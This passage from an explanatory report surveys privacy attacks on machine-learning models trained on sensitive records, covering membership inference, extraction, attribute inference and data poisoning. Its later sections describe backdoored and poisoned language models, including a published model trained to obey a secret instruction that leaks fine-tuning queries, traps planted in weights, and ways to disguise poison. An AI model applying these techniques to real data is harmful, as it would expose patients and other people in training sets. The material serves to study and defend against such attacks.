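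Mercor has confirmed much less than the extortion group Lapsus$ has claimed. Mercor told Nolan (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside specialists were investigating. Lapsus$ then said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims, and it was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data.

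The Next Web reports the four terabytes as fact, but its breakdown of the data comes from court filings and the hackers. That breakdown lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

Mercor's customers had a different concern, that their training methods might have leaked. A supplier of training data knows how each customer selects examples and what it tells the people who label them, and AI companies guard these methods closely. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Both evidently thought an exposure was possible, but as of early April nobody had publicly confirmed that any training methods had leaked.

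The first class action followed on 1 April, on behalf of more than 40,000 people. By late April there were at least seven, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents. The plaintiffs say that the breach exposed biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and they accuse Mercor of collecting and sharing too much data. No court had ruled on these allegations by then.

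If the hackers have the data they claim to have, they don't need to reidentify anyone in it, because the records include names. But a stolen database of named professionals, with their interviews and identity papers, would be an unusually good second source for a linkage attack to reidentify people in other datasets.

### What the lack of known victims can show

UK Biobank's committee puts the charity's record at fewer than one reidentification in 500,000 participants over 14 years, leaving aside the volunteer who helped the Guardian. That would be a very low rate if the charity heard about every case. Suppose instead that it hears about one case in a hundred. If 50 people had been reidentified, the chance that it had heard about none of them would be

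$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

It would take about 300 cases for the chance of hearing about none of them to fall to 5%. On that assumption, the same absence of known cases is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 1,700.

The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented. Nobody knows the real one, but there are reasons to think it is low. The charity's monitoring missed the Xianyu listings even though they were public advertisements, and someone who matches a record to a name on their own laptop leaves nothing online to find. The person identified may not notice either. Someone who loses a job offer because an employer has seen an old psychiatric diagnosis will probably never learn the reason.

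It's also quite possible that the true number is zero. Researchers who download half a million records to study heart disease have no use for the names, and the students and temporary staff who apparently advertised the data seem to have wanted money from other researchers. The lack of known cases is better evidence against some kinds of harm than others. If criminals had blackmailed many participants, some would probably have complained, particularly after the charity wrote to them about the listings. By 22 May, about 1,700 calls and emails about the incident had arrived, and the committee still knew of no participant who had been identified against their will.

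A larger version of the Guardian's test would be better evidence of the risk of reidentification than further years without complaints. Testers could recruit several hundred people, only some of them UK Biobank volunteers, collect a few ordinary facts about each, and try to find their records without knowing who was in UK Biobank. Counting the correct and incorrect matches would measure how often a realistic attacker would succeed, though not how often anyone tries.

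## Can a trained model give away the records it learned from?

Deleting every stolen copy of a dataset wouldn't be enough if a model trained on the data could reproduce it. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. The committee gave no estimate of how often this would work and asked for an expedited review. A check that searches exported files for tables of records would miss any records stored in a model's weights.

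Besides membership inference, an attacker who can only query a model might try to fill in a missing part of a record (attribute inference) or get the model to output training data (extraction). None of these attacks requires tampering with training, although poisoning the training data can make them easier.

### Why models memorise rare records

When thousands of patients share a pattern, such as high blood sugar and a diagnosis of diabetes, training can lower the loss on all of their records by fitting the pattern. But when a patient has a combination that nobody else has, training can lower the loss on that record only by changing the weights to fit that one patient.

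*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that accurate models may have to memorize some of their training records. Suppose 5,000 of the 500,000 patients in a table are each the only example of their kind. If these kinds are just as common among future patients, they will make up 1% of those patients, and a model that ignored the 5,000 records would do badly on that 1%. Some of the 5,000 are flukes or typing errors that don't help with future patients, but a single example isn't enough to tell which. Training that memorizes the useful records therefore memorizes the useless ones too, a problem that *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) also analyses.

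The argument depends on rare groups making up a sizable share of the data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) puts that share at perhaps 5% to 10% and questions whether the theory extends to more typical datasets. The theory probably fits hospital records better than most data because they cover thousands of rare diseases.

Careful training does not prevent memorisation. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news. They trained a model too small to store the whole text, and stopped training before its performance on unseen text began to decline. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number.

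### Membership inference as a guessing game

In a thought experiment, a referee tosses a coin to decide whether a patient's record goes into the training data. The attacker has the record, can query the finished model, and must guess whether the record was used to train it. An attacker who learns nothing from the model will be right half the time.

The simplest strategy is to guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model's loss on it is low, meaning that the model gives the right answer with confidence. This fails on easy records. The record of a healthy 30-year-old with a normal blood test will produce a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it.

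A stronger attacker trains reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that a record that scores well only under the target model has probably been memorised, while one that also scores well under a reference model is just easy to predict.

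Suppose the reference models trained with the record have an average loss on it of 1.0, and those trained without it average 1.6. In both groups the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the target model's loss is 1.1, the evidence for membership is

$$\frac{P(\text{loss}=1.1 \mid \text{in})}{P(\text{loss}=1.1 \mid \text{out})} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(1.1-1.6)^2-(1.1-1.0)^2}{2\times 0.3^2}\right) \approx 3.8$$

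A loss of 1.1 is 3.8 times as likely if the record was in the training data. An attacker who initially saw a 50% chance that the record was in the data should now be about 79% sure that it was.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of attack on a scale that few attackers could afford. They trained more than 4,000 language models with up to a billion weights each, and used 128 reference models for each attack. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that an attack scores a random member of the training set higher than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

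When the models trained on the amount of text usually recommended for their size and went through it only once, as is common for large language models, the AUC stayed below 0.7. One model that trained on much less text reached 0.753 after a single pass. Repeated passes also made the attack more successful, raising the AUC for another model from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

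Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were. Random picks would have included about 500, because half of all the candidates were in the training set. If only one candidate in a hundred had been, then at the same error rates about 2.4% of the texts the attack picked would have been in the training set.

The model trained by the three hospitals in the invented example might be more exposed than these language models, because the hospitals have far less data and would probably go through it many times. They might also start with a finished language model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own notes. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) warns that fine-tuned models memorise more sensitive data and pose a greater privacy risk.

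### When membership is the secret

If the hospitals' table covers nearly everyone in a city, learning that a neighbour was in it reveals almost nothing. But if a model had learned only from the patients of one addiction clinic, finding out that the neighbour was in the training set would reveal that they had been a patient there.

The attacker still needs some data about the person to test. An insurer might hold a customer's blood results and prescriptions without knowing that the customer had attended a particular clinic, and could use them to query that clinic's model. Someone who already had the clinic's notes would learn nothing from the answer. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) points out that membership in the training data can reveal where a person received care, and that an attack would be much more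 worrying if it worked with only a little information about the patient.

### How the choice of test texts changes the result

Many early studies reported much more successful attacks on language models than Hayes and colleagues did. These studies often treated articles written before a model's training ended as members of the training set, and later articles as non-members. An attack could then score well by recognising newer topics and names, without detecting any memorisation. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that the reported success came largely from how researchers chose the two groups. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) agrees that mismatched groups inflate apparent memorisation, and proposes a statistical correction.

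In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public. They first matched texts from the training data with texts outside it by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. To check the matching, they trained a classifier to separate the two groups by their words alone, without access to the model. It scored 0.50, no better than chance. The best of 18 attacks then reached an average AUC of only 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the texts, scores moved by as much as 0.42, more than the best attack's 0.18 margin over guessing.

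Another way to get a fair test is to choose at random which texts go into training. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this with invented biographies, book passages and other texts, adding each between 0 and 256 times. The table gives the AUC of the best of four simple attacks on the study's largest model, which has eight billion weights.

| Copies in the training data | Invented biographies | Passages from little-known books |
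|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These attacks can barely detect a text that appears once in a huge collection, but they easily detect one that appears 64 times. Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions, and that adding more unrelated text weakened the effect. When they added the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorised them.

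Even an attack that is weak on single records can show whether a model learned from a whole dataset. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 and its scores are bell-shaped. With 1,000 records from the dataset and 1,000 similar ones known to be outside the training data, the gap between the two groups' average scores would be about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. A hospital could use such a test to find out whether someone had trained a model on its stolen records, but it would need a fair comparison group, so it would face the matching problem again.

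### Extracting a secret number

Carlini and colleagues measured how much a model reveals about a secret by planting one. They added a sentence with a random number to the training data, trained the model, and ranked every possible number by how likely the model rated it. If $|R|$ is the number of candidates, the secret's exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

A six-digit patient number has a million possible values, so its maximum exposure, reached when the true number ranks first, is $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$. If the true number ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10, and an attacker who tries the numbers in ranked order will need 1,000 guesses instead of about 500,000 on average. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses. A rank in the middle of the list gives an exposure of 1, which is typical of a number that was never in the training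 data.

The risk of extracting a secret depends as much on the number of candidates as on its exposure. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in Gmail. Phrases that occurred once in a billion training sequences had negligible exposure, and even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached only about 10. Some of these phrases contained three secret words. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are eight trillion possible combinations, so an exposure of 10 still leaves nearly eight billion guesses, compared with fewer than 1,000 for a six-digit number.

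A model may not print a secret even when the secret's exposure is high. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses the same formula, measures recovery separately because a model may rank the right code first and still generate something else. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the planted number ranked first out of a billion, but the model's most likely first digit was wrong.

An attacker can also detect that a text was in the training data and still find it hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their attack had correctly identified as training data. Even for the easiest one, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words) right.

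### What extracted books show

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all the text of a few books from commercial language models, though most of their experiments recovered 10% or less.

Estimates of how much text a model can reproduce from its training data depend on what counts as a match. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that commercial models, after fine-tuning on one author's books, could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of other copyrighted books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) calls the measurement invalid. The measurement counts any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage, whereas researchers normally require about 37. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could leak some of the wording.

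The evidence for memorisation includes long matches as well as short ones. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found passages hundreds of words long, and 90% of those over 150 words did not appear in two large collections of web text, which suggests that the models had trained on complete copies of the books. Cooper, who has published competing measurements, accepts the long passages as genuine. But the 85% to 90% figure needs a control, such as the same test on books written after the models' training ended, to show how many of the short matches are coincidences.

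For patients, the main lesson from the books is that a model can retain very long texts. Popular books appear online in many copies and quotations, so they are closer to the bottom row of the Hubble table than the top one, whereas a single admission note might appear only once.

### Filling in a missing attribute

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a record uses the model to fill in the rest. Wei and colleagues tested this on their invented biographies, which listed nine facts about each person, such as birthplace, university and email address. When a biography had appeared 16 times in the training data of a model with eight billion weights, an attacker who knew all the other facts could almost always pick the missing one from a list of candidates. Attackers who knew only the name did much worse.

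Removing exact duplicates may not solve the problem. When the group trained models on reworded versions of each biography, attacks that used only the name became more accurate for the biographies with the most versions. Hospital data contain many such repetitions. The diagnosis of someone with a chronic illness might appear in dozens of notes and bills, worded differently each time, and only very thorough cleaning would reduce these to one.

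Wei and colleagues also added chat logs under random usernames. When the chats had appeared 64 times, their model matched a description of a person's interests and background to the right username, out of ten options, 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The description was not in the logs, so the attack had to rely on what the chats implied.

A model can correctly infer a fact about a patient without having memorised that patient's record. For example, a model that has learned that certain drugs treat HIV can infer the infection from a prescription, even for a patient who was never in the training data. To measure how much privacy a patient loses by being in the dataset, researchers have to compare predictions for patients inside and outside it.

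### A model trained on hospital records

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, a research dataset of hospital records without names. The group took part of a patient's history, removed any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and had the model generate many continuations. They flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

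They flagged nobody using age alone, the only demographic information for this model. Age carried a weak signal, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62 across the three groups of diagnoses, but not enough to push any patient over the threshold. The following results are from tests using the first 50 codes of a patient's history.

| Sensitive diagnosis | Patients who have it | Patients flagged | Precision | Recall |
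|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease, such as HIV or hepatitis | 4.7% | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health condition | 6.0% | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

An attacker with 50 codes would therefore miss almost nine in ten of the mental health diagnoses, but would usually be right about the patients they flagged. Being correctly flagged still harms those patients, whether the model memorised their records or made a sound inference.

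Some of the model's predictions were sound inferences. For example, it predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is common in people with the infection. The researchers were more suspicious of a prediction of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls, though a doctor might well ask such a patient about drinking.

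The table has no comparison with patients outside the training set, so the results can't show how much of the model's accuracy came from memorisation. The group had such patients and used them in its membership test. If the model had flagged them just as accurately, memorisation would have added little.

The researchers changed a patient's age and left the codes alone. They reasoned that if the prediction depended on memory of one person, a small change should make it collapse. In the two cases they describe in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions for patients of similar ages, which suggests it had learned a general pattern. But this test can miss memorisation, because an unusual sequence of codes alone may identify a patient, and the model could then reproduce the rest of the record whatever the age.

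The researchers also tested whether unusual patients were at greater risk. Prompts with an age and a code that occurred only once in the training data produced two worrying results, for dependence on sedatives and for a mild manic episode. In both cases, the code already implied the sensitive diagnosis, so the attacker would have known it beforehand. Among patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the dataset, the researchers flagged nobody, even with 50 codes. This doesn't refute the theory that rare records are the most exposed, because most of the sensitive diagnoses were much less common in this age group and the model tended to generate rare codes less often than they occurred in the data.

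The membership test found no significant difference between 10,000 records from inside and outside the training set. But it used a simple attack without reference models, so a stronger attack might detect a difference.

Another of the tests, which measured how well the model could reproduce the rest of a patient's history, is closer to the outcome that UK Biobank's committee fears. Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the closest matches were short sequences of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results, which a model could produce without having memorised any patient's record. The tests covered only one model, and both size and repeated training increase memorisation, so UK Biobank would need to test each model before letting its weights leave the platform.

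## How can corrupting a dataset expose the people in it?

Poisoning usually aims to change what a model does, but it can also expose the people in the training data. An attacker who can only query a model is limited to what it happened to memorise, but one who can also add records to the training data can choose them so that the model reveals more about other people. This can work even if the attacker can't read the dataset.

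### How much data an attacker must corrupt

Earlier studies of poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of typical length. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to poison such a model.

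The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger and several hundred tokens of gibberish. A model with the backdoor produced normal text until the trigger appeared in a prompt, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

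Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and when the attacker poisoned only the fine-tuning data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, well below the size of the largest commercial models.

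Getting 250 documents into a training set may not be difficult, because much of the text comes from the public web. *Poisoning Web-scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini and others, 2023) argues that attackers could realistically tamper with that text. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) gives Wikipedia backups as an example of a source that an attacker could poison.

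*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study in Nature Medicine, describes a simulated attack that planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount led to models that could endanger patients, according to a summary by AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency.

Neither result concerns privacy, because a model that writes gibberish on cue or gives bad medical advice hasn't revealed anything about the people in its training data. The figure of 250 documents also doesn't indicate how many records an attacker needs to expose someone, which can be far fewer.

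### Why extra copies of a record don't help

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) examines how poisoning a dataset can compromise privacy. The idea comes from cryptography, where someone who can alter an encrypted message can sometimes use that ability to decrypt it. The attacker adds records to the training data once and can then only query the finished model.

In ordinary membership inference, the attacker already has a patient's record and wants to know whether the hospitals trained their model on it. Adding many copies of the record to the training data, so that the model memorises it, makes this harder. The attacker has to distinguish a model trained with the patient's own record from one trained without it, and the copies make both models give the right answer with great confidence.

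The attacker should instead maximise the influence of the patient's own record. Tramèr and colleagues use "influence" to mean how much the model's behaviour changes when a record is in the training data.

### A vote among three neighbours

The idea works perfectly on a nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the simplest kinds of model. To classify a record, the program finds the $k$ most similar records in its training data and takes the majority label. Let $k = 3$, and suppose the patient's true label is "disease". The attacker adds three records:

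- an exact copy of the patient's record, labelled "disease"
- an exact copy labelled "no disease"
- an almost identical record, also labelled "no disease"

After training, the attacker asks the model to classify the patient's record.

| Is the patient in the training data? | The three nearest records | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The patient's own record (disease), the first copy (disease), the second copy (no disease) | Disease, by two votes to one |
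| No | The first copy (disease), the second copy (no disease), the near-copy (no disease) | No disease, by two votes to one |

The votes of the two exact copies cancel out. The third vote comes from the patient's own record if it is in the dataset, and from the near-copy if it isn't. One query therefore shows with certainty whether the record is there, provided that no other record is as close to the patient's as the near-copy. Three correctly labelled copies would have produced the answer "disease" in both cases.

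Poisoning can make a model leak whether a patient's record was in its training data, even if the model would not have leaked this otherwise. Without poisoning, if the patient belongs to a dense cluster of similar patients who all have the disease, deleting the record might not change the model's output on any query. An attacker could then do no better than guess, however many queries they made.

### Mislabelled copies in a neural network

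Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker can use mislabelled copies of a record to test whether the original is in a neural network's training data. The attacker adds several copies, all with the same wrong label, and the network learns to give that label. If the correctly labelled original is also in the training data, it pushes the weights in the other direction, and the network becomes noticeably less sure of the wrong label.

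The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For one photograph of a ship, unpoisoned models assigned the right label at least 99.98% confidence, whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, models that had also trained on the original assigned the right label between 0.4% and 28.5% confidence, while those that hadn't never assigned it more than 2.4%. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that a poisoned model had trained on the original.

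For 250 randomly chosen photographs, adding eight mislabelled copies of each to the training data raised the attack's true-positive rate from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If an attacker had 100,000 candidates, 1,000 of whom were in the training data, the attack without poisoning would correctly flag 70 of them and wrongly flag 99 other people, so about 41% of those flagged would be in the data. With poisoning, it would correctly flag 590 and still wrongly flag 99, raising that share to about 86%.

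The copies must all have the same wrong label. When each copy had a different label, the attack did worse than with no poisoning, because the network spread its confidence over many labels and the original had little effect on its output.

Poisoning also puts people with typical records at risk. The 5% of photographs that were easiest to detect were mostly odd ones, and the attack without poisoning found 73% of them at the same false-positive rate. It found only 0.1% of the hardest 5%, but adding four mislabelled copies of each raised this to 43%. A patient with a common disease and typical test results would normally be hard to detect, but an attacker can make that patient's record unusual by adding mislabelled copies of it.

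The attacker may not need much computing power. With 16 mislabelled copies, an attack that used one fixed threshold and no reference models worked nearly as well as one that used 128 reference models.

More recent evidence comes from in-context learning, where a developer puts example records into a language model's prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. *TabPATE* (2026) reports that 20 mislabelled copies raised the average AUC of membership inference from 0.73 to 0.96 across several tabular datasets. The AUC rose from 0.66 to 1.00 on a German credit dataset and from 0.60 to 0.83 on one about blood donation. Ten copies raised the blood donation AUC to 0.71, but the attack found no members at a false-positive rate of 1%, so those copies would not have helped an attacker who needed to avoid false alarms.

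### Missing attributes and secret numbers

Membership inference only confirms that someone was in a dataset. Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could infer a person's gender after learning everything else in that person's record. They used a table of demographic data on 48,842 people and a model that predicted whether each earned more than $50,000.

Without poisoning, the attack did worse than guessing gender from the other columns, so it gained nothing from the model having trained on that person. The researchers then added 16 mislabelled copies of each target, half with each gender. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 30% of the women, up from 1%. Four copies were enough to beat guessing from the other columns. Marital status was harder to infer. The true-positive rate rose from 4% to 18%, and guessing from the other columns was still better for an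 attacker who could accept a false-positive rate above 5%.

To test extraction, the last kind of attack, the researchers planted a six-digit secret after a passage of text and trained small language models on about three million tokens from Wikipedia. The attacker repeated the passage 64 times in the training data, each time followed by zeros. This made the models very confident that zeros came next, so the real secret was easier to detect. The median number of guesses needed to find it fell from 9,018 to 230.

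That 39-fold improvement requires an attacker who also chooses the text before the secret, as the designer of a patient form might. When the attacker knew that text but hadn't chosen it, poisoning raised the secret's average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2, which reduces the number of guesses needed by a factor of about 3.5. The training set was also tiny, and the 64 repetitions made up 0.3% of it. The backdoor experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share here too, but those experiments didn't measure privacy.

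### Making the poison harder to spot

The attackers in these experiments did not have to avoid detection. Exact duplicates with contradictory labels are easy to find in a table, and Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) object in *Privacy Backdoors* that developers who check their data would probably remove them.

The objection is weaker when records repeat naturally, as a chronically ill patient's notes and bills do, because a few contradictory labels among them would look like ordinary mistakes. The attacker also may not need exact copies. When Tramèr and colleagues gave the attacker only a similar picture of the same kind of object, the true-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. In the invented pipeline, one of the contractor's labellers could mislabel real notes without adding any records, but only for patients in the sample.

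Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, designed poisoned pictures that pass a visual check because they look normal and have the correct labels. To expose pictures of aeroplanes, for instance, they take a picture of something else and change its pixels slightly, so that a network processes it much like an aeroplane. The network then has to separate real aeroplanes from pictures it processes almost identically, and does so by memorising details of individual aeroplanes. The attacker needs some pictures similar to the victim's but doesn't need to know which ones the victim has.

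On one collection of images of everyday objects, this raised the AUC from 0.58 to about 0.87 and lowered the model's accuracy by only about two percentage points. The results for medical images were much weaker. On images of tissue samples that might contain cancer, the correctly labelled poison raised the AUC from 0.54–0.62, depending on the network, to 0.59–0.67. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified at most about 1.7% of members, barely better than guessing.

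Those figures come from a simple attack without reference models, so a stronger attack might reveal more. But the correctly labelled poison stopped working on everyday objects when the victim fine-tuned the whole network, as many developers do, instead of only its last layers. Mislabelled poison still worked, so an attacker may have to choose between a strong attack and one that is hard to notice.

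### Partners who train on encrypted data

An attacker who supplies a large part of the dataset can expose everyone else's records at once. Tramèr and colleagues simulated two organisations, such as hospitals, that each contribute half of the training data. The malicious one gives all its records the same label, which makes the other's differently labelled records look like exceptions. With the attacker wrongly flagging 0.1% of records outside the training data, poisoning raised the share of the victim's records it correctly identified from 9% to 16%. To identify half of the victim's records, the attacker had to wrongly flag 24% of outside records before poisoning, but only 3% afterwards.

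The attacker gains less than when targeting a specific person, but does not have to decide in advance whom to expose. They still need a candidate's record when they query the model.

This matters for organisations that use secure multiparty computation, cryptographic methods that let participants compute a joint result from their data with a guarantee that none of them learns anything beyond that result. In the textbook example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth, so the result reveals exactly one bit of information. When the result is a trained model, it can reveal far more, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much.

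A malicious partner can increase the leak without breaking the protocol, which lets each participant choose what data to submit. Encryption also stops the honest partner from inspecting the other's records and noticing, for example, that every row has the same label. If the three hospitals and the insurer trained their model this way, the insurer couldn't read the hospitals' tables during training, but it could still query the finished model to test whether particular customers were in them. It could also choose its own records to make that test more accurate.

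### Tampering with a downloaded model

If the partners fine-tune a model from a public website, an attacker could have tampered with its weights before publishing it. Checking the hospitals' data wouldn't reveal the tampering, because the attacker doesn't need to touch that data.

Wen and colleagues applied this to membership inference. For language models, their attacker first trains the model to memorise the records of interest and then publishes it. When a victim fine-tunes the model, it retains the records that are also in the victim's data and gradually forgets the others. The gap between the two groups' losses grows, and the attacker can measure it by querying the victim's model.

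They tested this on ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, which they fine-tuned on records of real hospital patients from the MIMIC-IV dataset and some invented ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, tampering raised the true-positive rate from 2.4% to 93.3%. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, the share of flagged candidates who were members would rise from about 2% to about 49%. The invented records may have been easier to detect than most real ones, since each linked a name to a rare disease absent from the model's original training data. The test also had only 75 targets.

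Attackers may not need an exact list of targets. In a test with another set of personal details, tampering raised the true-positive rate to 87% for the chosen records and to 66% for similar records the attacker hadn't chosen, compared with 5% for an untampered model. The attack was weaker when the victim used a common shortcut, training a small set of added weights and leaving the originals unchanged, but it still raised the true-positive rate from 2% to 33%. *PreCurious* (2024) similarly concludes that fine-tuning only a few weights doesn't reliably protect the data if someone has tampered with the starting model.

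Other attacks recover records that the attacker has never seen. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, a different paper with the same main title, built what they call data traps. A trap is a unit in the network that stays inactive for almost every record. Its output is

$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the record as a row of numbers, and the attacker has chosen the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that very few records make $h$ positive. When one does, the ordinary training step changes both:

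$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \, x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

Dividing the change in the weights by the change in the constant gives the record $x$. Suppose the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the derivative is 5 and the record is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). The constant then falls by 0.5 and the three weights fall by 0.10, 0.45 and 0.20. The attacker, who knows the original values, compares them with the final ones to find these changes, then divides 0.10, 0.45 and 0.20 by 0.5 to recover the record.

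Later training steps would normally overwrite these changes. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed the trap so that the first record it catches also switches it off, which keeps the numbers unchanged until training ends. They recovered dozens of training examples from image and text models, including nearly perfect copies of sentences. Some traps failed because they caught two records in the same step, which blends them, or because they didn't switch off. The attack also reduced the models' accuracy somewhat.

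The attacker needs the finished weights to read the traps in these larger models, and a hospital might never release those weights. Without them, the researchers reconstructed a record only from a simple network, by querying it. But a differently designed trap let them tell without error, using only queries, whether one chosen record had been in the training data.

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) extracted text from language models using only queries. In their attack, the publisher of a model trains it to obey a secret instruction to repeat queries from its training data. After a company fine-tunes the model on its own private queries, the same instruction retrieves those instead. In the best realistic case, the researchers recovered 76.3% of 5,000 private queries word for word. This rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew the opening words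 of the queries.

The fine-tuning data were general instructions and questions about finance, not medical notes. The attack also depends on the model being trained to predict users' queries as well as the answers, which several popular training programs do by default. A hospital that put patient notes in the queries and kept that default could expose the notes themselves.

### When poisoning makes the test wrong

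Poisoning can also ruin membership inference. Mangaokar and colleagues replaced some of the texts used to fine-tune a language model, so that members looked like non-members and vice versa. They counted a text as a member if the training data contained a close match, such as a passage with the same run of seven tokens. In one setting, the best test's AUC fell from 0.647 on clean data to 0.089 after poisoning. Chance would give 0.5, so the test now usually ranked non-members above members.

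They also proved that accurate tests are vulnerable for the same reason that they are accurate. If $A_{\text{clean}}$ is a test's advantage over guessing on clean data and $A_{\text{poisoned}}$ is its advantage on poisoned data, then

$$A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{poisoned}} \leq \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures how imperfectly the attacker's substitutes imitate the texts that would normally produce the opposite result. If the imitation is perfect, $\delta$ is zero. A test with an advantage of 0.3 on clean data then has an advantage of at most −0.3 on poisoned data, because a test that responds strongly to real evidence of membership responds just as strongly to a good imitation of it.

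This doesn't contradict Tramèr and colleagues, because the attackers have different aims. In *Truth Serum*, the poisoner also runs the test, and poisons the reference models in the same way to learn what to expect. In the newer study, somebody else runs the test and doesn't know about the poison. An AUC of 0.089 would be as useful as 0.911 to anyone who knew that the scores were reversed. But the attacker already had to know which texts were members to reverse the scores, and so had nothing to learn from the result.

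Tests that combine evidence from a whole dataset also failed. For texts that really were in the training data, the p-value rose from 0.007, strong evidence of membership, to 0.999, no evidence. For texts that weren't, it fell from 0.952 to below 0.001. A thief who trained a model on a hospital's stolen records could use this kind of poisoning to hide it, and someone with a grudge could make an honest company look guilty. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, because testing the attack on a model's original training would have cost too much.

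### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

None of these studies documents a real case in which someone poisoned a dataset to identify the people in it. The researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, mostly on public data. A breach investigation would be more likely than a machine learning paper to reveal a real case, so the absence of one from these studies is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Victims might also not notice an attack, because a few mislabelled duplicates look like clerical errors and the attacker's queries can look like normal use.

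Such attacks are probably rare, because anyone who can copy a dataset, as the people behind the UK Biobank listings apparently could, has no need to poison it. Poisoning is useful to people who can add data but can't read the rest, such as a clinic that submits bills or a partner in encrypted training. Tampering with a free model is useful to its publisher.

Most of these attacks also don't identify the person behind an unknown record, because the attacker starts with a person whose data they largely have. Data traps and the secret instruction can recover records the attacker has not seen, but if those records contain no names, the attacker still needs a linkage attack to identify anyone.

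## Why is a tampered model hard to tell from a clean one?

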